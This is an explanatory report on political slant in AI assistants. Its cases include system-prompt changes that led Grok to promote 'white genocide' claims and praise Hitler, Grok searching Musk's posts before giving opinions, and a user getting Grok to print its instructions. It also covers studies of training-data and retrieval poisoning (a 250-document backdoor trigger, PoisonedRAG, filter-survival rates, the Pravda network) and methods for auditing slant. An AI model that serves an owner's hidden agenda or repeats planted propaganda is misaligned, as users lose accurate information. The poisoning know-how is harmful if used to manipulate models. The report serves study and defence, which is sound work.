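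In February, someone at xAI added an instruction for Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to eWeek, a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and had it print its instructions. A model can invent such a list, but xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that this line was real. Fortune (2025) reports that he told users it was added without asking anyone by an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users complained.

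Babuschkin pointed out that xAI deliberately left its prompts open for users to read, but he made no new promise. The open prompts did not explain every change in Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), in April Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control, but an ordinary model update could also have caused the change.

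At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to write about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the name of HBO's streaming service. Users noticed at once, a New York Times reporter documented the replies the same day, and CNBC reproduced them. Grok's own explanations were useless as evidence because they conflicted. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea, but told other users that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real.

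xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy, and that whoever made it had got around the existing review. The company made three promises:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code
- to add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review
- to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock

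It did not say who was responsible. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that it also did not explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access to the prompt, or why nobody noticed at first.

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and, according to PolitiFact, "proudly" adopted the name "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which had mistakenly restored some old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

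xAI then removed instructions one at a time to find the ones responsible, and published the result, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduces. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others had it match the tone of the post it was answering, so a hateful thread drew hateful replies. xAI apologised, deleted the old code and promised to publish the new prompt. The account is plausible, but it leaves out a deliberate change made two days earlier. On 6 July, according to The Decoder's summary of the Times analysis, xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and The Decoder blames that instruction for the posts.

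The same week, when users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject such as Israel and Palestine, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison (2025) found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and doubted that a hidden one existed. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model generated reasoning that it had no opinions as an AI and that xAI had made it, then searched for the views of Musk or the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis".

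### What is known about intent

Musk's public statements are the strongest evidence of a deliberate slant. In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The instruction of 6 July followed, and when the Times tested the version with that instruction, it associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016. On another occasion Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

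In these cases the owner stated an aim, and the assistant's answers then moved towards it. For the violence question, outsiders also know what instruction was given between the statement and the change in answers. People outside a company are unlikely to get much stronger proof of intent than this.

The evidence that Musk was behind the February and May changes is weaker. xAI confirmed both instructions, and both suited Musk, who had often raised claims of "white genocide". But no public record shows that he ordered either one, and the company's account that employees acted alone may be true. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender people. Grok's praise of Hitler was probably unintended, since xAI shut the bot down, although someone had chosen to make Grok more offensive.

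Grok's searches for Musk's posts gave his views extra influence over its answers, apparently without any instruction to do so. Auditors therefore can't treat an answer that favors an assistant's owner as proof that the owner asked for it. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, recalls a later period when Grok described Musk as smarter than Albert Einstein, and the same caution applies there.

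### What became of the promises

xAI did publish prompts, but the record was incomplete within two months. The line about not being afraid to offend, which xAI itself blamed for the July posts, was missing from the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found. Staff were copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested automating it.

Even so, xAI was more open than most. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (late 2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading models. xAI seems to have stopped publishing updates after that. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the collection, listed the last change as six months old at the end of May 2026. xAI may have made no changes in that time, but it had rewritten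 its prompts at least three times in ten days in July 2025.

Another reason for doubt is that, in Convovo's October 2026 test, each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. These may be harmless technical instructions, but xAI once published material of this kind. In 2025, its public collection included the text it inserts into developers' requests.

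Review and monitoring happen inside the company, which makes them harder to check. The July update reached the public less than eight weeks after xAI promised stricter review. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but by its own timeline the bot stayed on until about 3 p.m. A team working around the clock should have been faster. No comparable test of the review or the monitoring exists for 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that Grokipedia appears to have stopped updating its articles on 24 April 2026 without any announcement from xAI.

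Even complete publication would cover only one way to steer an assistant. The Decoder notes that xAI discloses little about Grok's training data or how it adjusts the model's behaviour.

### Slant that a state or an owner asks for

Chinese law requires a slant. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, oblige services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. The government presents the rules as a balance between development and security. A 2024 technical standard turns them into tests. A provider must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history,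 and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. A provider therefore cannot comply by having its model avoid politics altogether.

Chinese companies meet these requirements partly with filters and partly in training. In early 2025, users saw DeepSeek's app begin to answer questions on forbidden subjects, then delete the answer and suggest a different topic. People who ran the open-weight model on their own computers avoided that filter, but the model still refused many such questions or gave the official position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is not a neutral party, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models.

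An audit built around Western controversies could miss a slant that a state requires. Timoneda tested DeepSeek on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change and Nazism, and on the last two it gave the same firm answers as most of its American competitors. To find such a slant, an auditor has to ask about the subjects that state cares about, in the state's language as well as in English.

The research group Policy Genome reported in January 2026 that Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, mostly repeated Kremlin claims about the war in Ukraine when asked in Russian and refused to answer when asked in English. In one case it began a correct answer about the killings in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal. This is good evidence of a filter, because it shows that the model could produce the answer, but it does not show whether the state demanded the filter or Yandex installed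 it as a precaution.

Some owners advertise their slant. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched chatbots in January 2024. In its system prompt for the default one, Arya, Gab instructed it to treat the Holocaust as exaggerated and climate change as a scam, and users got it to repeat those instructions. Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, had promoted the project as a Christian and conservative alternative to Silicon Valley's AI, so users can guess the chatbot's politics even if they don't know about the Holocaust instruction. Truth Social's search tool is harder to judge, because its sources were one-sided but its answers were mostly like Perplexity's own.

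By contrast, xAI promises "political neutrality" and a "maximally truth-seeking" assistant. A slant in Grok is therefore more deceptive than an equally large one in Arya, and auditors can test Grok against xAI's public commitment.

### Why crude steering was caught, and whether subtle steering would be

xAI's safeguards had little to do with how quickly people noticed the Grok incidents. In May the replies were about the wrong subject, and they appeared in public, where strangers could compare them. The July posts were shocking enough to spread by themselves. In February, one curious user asked for the instructions and got them. In a private app with a prompt that the model does not repeat, an instruction to choose slightly less flattering facts about one party would give nobody a reason to take a screenshot.

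*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) shows how small a slant researchers can measure and how much work it takes. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

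With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Personalised answers also differed from unpersonalised ones by about 0.1 points more than two unpersonalised answers differed from each other. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary, and nothing suggests that OpenAI intended the effect. But an operator could deliberately produce an effect of the same size, and no single user would be able to see it.

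Averages can hide a large change. Timoneda used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked Grok about abortion. He scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). In February 2026 Grok 3 agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberals, whose answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, but strongly conservative users got 0.83. Because Grok usually declined to take a position, an auditor who counted each refusal as a neutral 5 would have recorded 5.10 for the old version and 4.72 for the new one, and might have concluded that little had changed. Timoneda cannot say whether xAI intended the change. He could compare the versions only because he had saved the earlier conversations, since Grok 3 is no longer available to test.

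*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a cheaper way to detect that an assistant has been altered. The method asks an assistant the same open-ended questions on two dates, several times each, and converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It measures the average similarity between the two batches, then repeatedly shuffles answers between them to see how often a gap as large as the real one arises by chance. In one experiment, the researchers instructed models to believe a conspiracy theory without mentioning it, then asked only general political questions. The test detected every altered version of two OpenAI models and 61 of 62 altered versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With system prompts based on Grok 4's real one, it detected all 37 altered versions and raised no false alarms on 13 unaltered ones.

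An outsider can detect a subtle change in an assistant from its answers alone. The test does not identify the direction of the change or the reason for it, and a harmless model update could also trigger it. It also requires answers from before the change, so it cannot detect a slant that an operator has applied since launch.

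## Whether outsiders can slant an assistant through the web

Text that outsiders publish on the web can reach an assistant through its training data or through retrieval. Text in the training data has no effect until a model trained on it is released, whereas a retrieved page can affect an answer the day it appears online. People who argue publicly about Russian propaganda in chatbots often treat these two paths as one, although evidence about one proves little about the other.

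### State media in training data

The most thorough work on training data is a set of six studies by Waight and colleagues that traced the influence of state-controlled media, mainly in China.

The researchers examined CulturaX, an open collection of cleaned web text for training models. It derives from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. They compared its nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents with two sets of articles that the Chinese state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political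 leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other sites had copied the text, so a developer who excluded official sites would still have kept most of it.

Commercial developers don't disclose their training data, so the second study tested their models indirectly. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data.

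The third study tested whether such text changes a model. The researchers took a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, whose training data had included very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of text: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and used another model to compare the answers with those of a version without the extra pretraining. After 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's output described China as a democracy and not an autocracy.

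The experiment used only six thousand articles, but its conditions favoured a large effect. The model had been trained on little other Chinese text, and the articles came late in training, when examples tend to influence a model most. A commercial developer mixes such articles with a vast amount of other text. The experiment shows that scripted news can slant a model, but it does not measure how much scripted news has slanted any product.

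In the fourth study, researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated to hide the original language. On questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When a language model judged the answers, the gap between languages was wider in larger models (88.2% for Claude Opus, 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet). The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

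The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government when asked in its own language rather than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable to the government. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English. This is only a correlation, and text in a country's own language may be more favourable to that country for reasons unrelated to state control. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, and base their argument on all six studies together. They report that three of the studies, including the 37-country comparison, gave the same results on the newest models available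 at publication.

None of this proves that a government set out to influence language models, and the researchers believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

Few outsiders could copy the effect. Waight and colleagues expect it to be strongest when an institution produces a great deal of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and little used in other countries. A government that controls a national press can meet all three conditions. A contractor who writes in English about American politics cannot meet the language condition and would struggle to produce enough text.

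### How much planted text it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. The number barely changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker would therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data as was commonly assumed.

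The trigger phrase planted in these models made them produce random text. That is easy to measure, but it is very different from getting a model to claim that one side started a war. No other document in the training data shows what should follow a meaningless trigger, whereas a political claim has to compete with everything else people have written on the subject. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't show how many it would take to plant a political slant, though people often quote it as if it did.

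Planted text also has to survive the developer's processing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance of this for comments that outsiders leave on other people's web pages. For a page picked at random from Common Crawl, the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The first number is not a filter. It is the share of 181,857 sampled pages that had comments at all. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after software had extracted the text from the page. The third is the share of those that passed the developer's filters, of which there were three:

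- Simple rules on such things as length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of pages.
- A language filter, which kept only English, let through 40.4% of the remainder.
- A program that scores the quality of writing let through 47.1% of what was left.

The simple rules removed the most, at 71.2% of the pages that reached them. Of the pages with genuine comments, 7.2% passed all three filters, only slightly more than of those with planted comments. The filters apply to whole pages, so they hardly distinguish between the two. These figures describe one openly published set of filters, and the researchers simulated the planting instead of posting on live sites. Spam defences would lower the chance of a planted comment reaching the training data. A developer who wants text in many languages would not apply the English filter, which would probably raise that chance.

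The researchers point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection. This comparison assumes that someone has tried to comment on every page in the crawl. At the same rate, getting 250 documents through would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Automated spam could do this, but it would be hard to do unnoticed.

The same researchers measured how surviving text affects a model. They trained models of five sizes on web text mixed with small amounts of material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the shift in percentage points for the smallest and largest models, compared with a clean model of the same size.

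| Model size | Planted share of training text | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer questions, used only clean examples here. At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift afterwards, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This trend favours defenders, but it may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger than any tested here. The result also suggests why owners have an advantage over outsiders, since an owner can fine-tune on slanted text last, so that no later training reduces the slant.

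One common kind of processing is to have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In the researchers' test, planted gibberish survived rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. A developer who rewrites its data may therefore be well protected against the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues demonstrated, but much less so against ordinary propaganda.

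Speakers of smaller languages are probably at greater risk, because an attacker can produce a large share of the text in those languages by publishing relatively little. This is consistent with the conditions that Waight and colleagues give for state media.

### The Pravda network

Most of the dispute about retrieval concerns the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which has no connection with the better-known site Pravda.ru. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gives the fullest description in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It counted 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. The network started in April 2022. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied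 Crimea. The network's sites only republish content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted about 20,000 articles published across the network every 48 hours. Pulse-Z reports a later estimate from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) of up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

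The American Sunlight Project (2025) concluded that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, because it publishes so many articles for so few readers. The project called this practice "LLM grooming". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, calls this purpose almost certain. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

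This evidence is circumstantial. Dougan described a strategy, but NewsGuard does not show that he runs the network. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor who has to show volume would also publish many articles that nobody reads. The 2025 paper also observes that the sites translate whatever pro-Kremlin sources produce, including stories that Western media cover heavily. Operators who understood how assistants pick their sources would concentrate on subjects that nobody else covers.

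DFRLab found articles from the network in Common Crawl, along with signs that some models had trained on them. An article in Common Crawl still has to pass each developer's filters. The network's material can also reach models through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia contributors using the network's sites as sources, which can bring in material from sanctioned outlets, such as RT, without naming them. Developers value Wikipedia for training and assistants often retrieve it, so a claim that stays there may spread further than it would from the network's own pages.

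### Why the audits disagree

Four audits between 2025 and 2026 asked how often assistants repeat this kind of material, and their headline rates run from 5% to 33%.

| Audit | Size | Questions | What counted against the assistant | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 answers, 10 assistants | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | 33% |
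| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 answers, 4 assistants | 13 questions, 5 of them from NewsGuard | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions to each of 6 assistants | 15 false claims, each asked in two ways | Any failure to reject the claim clearly | About 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 answers, 5 models | 6,000 questions generated by software | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

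NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked assistants about each one neutrally, then with a question that assumed the claim was true, and then in the role of someone who wanted to produce misinformation. The last version sometimes included instructions for bypassing the assistant's safeguards. A third of the questions therefore tested whether assistants will help a propagandist, which has little to do with what they tell an ordinary user. NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for the three versions in that report.

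Its evidence that the network caused the false answers is also weaker than the headline implies. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a false story on one of the network's sites, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Two of the ten assistants never cite sources, which explains some of the gap. But the network republishes claims that also appear elsewhere, so the assistants may have found many of them there.

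Scoring rules can affect the reported rate as much as the questions do. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard found false information in 28% of 330 answers and no real answer in another 12%, which it combined into a "fail rate" of 40%. Non-answers may be unhelpful, but they don't spread propaganda. Under the same rule, the March audit's fail rate would have been 52% instead of 33%.

Alyukov and colleagues wrote their paper partly as a reply to NewsGuard. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, nearly all from Copilot, linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support a falsehood. The others mostly warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation outlet, though about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting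 reports", which gives a fabricated story more credibility than it deserves.

Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked, and these produced no Pravda links. NewsGuard's highly specific questions produced 14 links, and questions that the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda stories produced 20. The researchers attribute this pattern to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so an assistant that searches for an invented event will find only the pages of whoever invented it.

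Their criticism of NewsGuard is mostly fair. NewsGuard's questions were obscure, some aimed to defeat safeguards, and it did not release the full set. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as failures. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer succeeded if it called the claim misinformation and failed if it repeated the claim with only a warning. That is strict but defensible, since a reader may skip the warning. Their own study is also small, as they acknowledge, and it cannot rule out that the model invented some of the false answers.

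The two explanations are less opposed than the argument suggests. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who co-wrote NewsGuard's report, describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will be the only source on many obscure subjects, whether or not it targets them. Its intent makes little difference to the assistant's operator, because in either case the assistant should tell the user that it found no reliable source. Intent matters more to a regulator who has to prove it.

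NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) left out the malicious questions. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025, and asked about each one both neutrally and as if it were true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six assistants corrected the claim. Overall, they rejected the false claims about three quarters of the time. Some of the remaining answers were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, when it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Six paragraphs later, it added that it could find no official confirmation.

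Unlike the other audits, NPR's also put the same questions to ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, and an assistant's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the claim at all. By that measure, the assistants did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse. Google's summaries rejected most of the false claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed to reject most of those for which a summary appeared. An auditor who tests only a company's chatbot may therefore miss worse results from its search summaries.

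Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and said it had already updated some of the answers. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces a summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company. Anyone who now repeats the test with the same questions will partly be measuring these fixes.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes by far the largest audit, which used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. The models' answers agreed with the propaganda's narratives less than 10% of the time even on questions built from it, and less often still on ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view of an event, they questioned it more than half the time. They sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news far more often. No model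 was best at everything. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Size matters, as a rough calculation shows. If an audit finds a rate *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

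For NPR's 180 answers and a rate of 25%, this gives a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. But those answers concern only 15 claims, and assistants that search the same web will tend to fail on the same ones. If the answers about each claim either all failed or all passed, *n* would be 15 and the margin would be 22 points. With 6,000 questions and a rate of 10%, the margin is less than one point, although questions generated from the same articles are not fully independent either.

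A small sample can make a rate too low as well as too high, however. Alyukov and colleagues used fewer questions than NewsGuard and found the lowest rate of the four. The choice of questions explains more of the difference. NewsGuard picks claims because they are false, specific and circulating, and assistants are most likely to get such claims wrong. Software that draws thousands of questions from propaganda will also produce many about familiar arguments, for which good sources are plentiful. Greene and Shapiro also measured something broader, since a Kremlin narrative can consist of opinions, while NewsGuard tests only provably false claims.

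Greene and Shapiro's test better reflects the average risk for someone asking about the war, while NewsGuard's better reflects the risk on the day a new fabrication appears. Neither measures how many people see a false answer, because that depends on how often people ask such questions. The companies that run the assistants know how often, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that they publish aggregated figures.

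Some of the higher rates count citations of state media rather than false claims. An assistant can cite a Russian state news agency for what the Russian foreign minister said without repeating a falsehood. ISD put 300 questions about the war to four assistants in five languages, and nearly one in five answers referred to a Russian state-controlled outlet, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) reports that such sources appeared more often when the question was biased or malicious. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes a higher figure from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, which said 57% of answers contained state-aligned propaganda. That figure is based on how often assistants cited state-aligned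 media on global conflicts.

Citations are still worth counting because they can send readers to the outlets cited, some of which the European Union has sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that mainstream assistants were still citing one sanctioned outlet in July 2026. Such citations may also be a warning sign of a bad answer. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to reject a false claim than in those where it rejected one. The sources may have misled the model, or a lack of good sources on a subject may lead to both the bad citation and the bad answer.

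The NPR test and the one by Alyukov and colleagues used only English, so their results probably make assistants look better than they are in other languages. In a separate NewsGuard test, assistants repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

Together, the audits suggest that outsiders are unlikely to slant an assistant broadly through retrieval on any subject that reliable media cover well. They have a much better chance with a narrow claim that is new or obscure, until somebody publishes a correction. In unpublished work cited by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich likewise found that assistants are less accurate when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and others also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

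### Paid placement and research agents

Companies have their own reasons to influence assistants. Waight and colleagues expect publishers to try, so as to be easier to find and gain readers and subscribers. Marketing firms already sell such help under names such as "generative engine optimisation", modelled on "search engine optimisation", the older trade of raising a site's rank in search results. Much of the work is harmless, such as stating clearly on a company's own site what it makes. It becomes deceptive when a client pays for reviews, rankings or articles that look independent, because an assistant may then present an advertisement as the general opinion.

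Governments can buy the same service. In September 2025, the American firm Clock Tower X filed papers with the US Justice Department describing its plan to create websites and other content on behalf of Israel to influence how GPT conversations frame their subjects. A contract like this is direct evidence of intent, which researchers have never had for the Pravda network, but it doesn't show that the plan worked.

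Buying advertisements through the automated exchanges that place them on web pages does not seem to get an advertiser's text into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* also examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text from any advertiser, because the advertisements load only after a page opens in a browser. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages fully, most of the advertisements were in separate frames that the collecting software could not read. They did not test sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text and a crawler would collect like any other article.

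Retrieval is riskier for research agents, which are assistants that run many searches on their own, read dozens of pages and write a report. What an agent reads early on influences what it searches for next, so a planted page can affect more than one sentence of the report. As with any assistant that reads web pages, false claims are harder to block than hidden instructions.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues inserted five false texts per target question into a database of millions of texts, and the model then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. This is worrying for anyone whose agent searches a collection that outsiders can add to. It applies less directly to the open web, where planted pages must first outrank others in a search engine.

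Longer research should help when a correction exists somewhere. Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington, who tests AI search tools, told NPR that asking an assistant to recheck the evidence usually improves the answer, and that assistants have found corrections for him that existed only in Turkish. In a data void, more searching may only turn up more copies of the same claim. An agent that counts pages would treat twenty Pravda sites carrying the same story as twenty sources instead of one.

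The user of a research agent is also less likely to notice a slant. A reader can check the links in a three-sentence summary, but few people will check a hundred links in a report. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages. People who rely on research agents' reports should at least check the claims that rest on a single source or on several sites with the same text.

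## How to test an assistant for deliberate slant

The audits of Russian propaganda reported such different rates largely because their designers chose different questions and counted different answers as failures. An auditor who suspects a deliberate slant should choose the questions and define a failure before collecting any answers. Otherwise the company can reply, sometimes correctly, that the auditor kept asking until a bad answer appeared.

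### Stating the suspicion and matching the questions

A suspicion is testable only if some set of answers would disprove it. "This assistant is biased" is too vague to test, but "When asked to assess a governor, this assistant mentions more failures if the governor is a Democrat" can be tested by counting the failures mentioned in each answer. The auditor should write down and date the claim before examining the answers, because anyone who searches a few thousand answers will find some difference that looks like a slant.

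The next step is to write questions in matched pairs that differ only in the side, the name or the language. Matching by side is the easiest. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes asking a model for the same kind of help from two opposing political positions, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, and comparing the answers.

Names are harder to match, because real politicians have different records and a fair assistant would describe them differently. An auditor can isolate the effect of party by inventing two candidates with the same record and different parties. But this test would miss a slant trained into a model about one real politician. The audit therefore also needs real names, and a rival assistant's answers to show how much of the difference in descriptions comes from the politicians' records.

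Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a test by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Researchers put the same 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election to four assistants in Latvian, Russian and English, and collected 18,263 answers over ten weeks. Of the Russian answers, 34.6% cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% of the English answers and 4% of the Latvian ones. Poor search in minority languages alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because in a similar study of Sweden's election the rate was 20.9% in Russian but below 1% in Arabic and Somali.

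### Choosing a comparison

If a fifth of an assistant's answers favour the government, the auditor still has to estimate what the share would be without interference. Rival assistants provide a rough baseline. In the Latvian study, 57.5% of Gemini's Russian answers cited hostile sources, compared with 16.8% for OpenAI's search service. Both search the same web, so Propastop concludes that the companies' choice of sources must explain part of the gap. However, this comparison shows only how an assistant differs from its rivals, and they may all share a slant.

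An earlier version of the same assistant is a closer comparison, if someone saved its answers. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost completely stopped citing the Russian state outlets Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti. An auditor who tested it in only one week would have reported a citation rate that did not hold a few days earlier or later.

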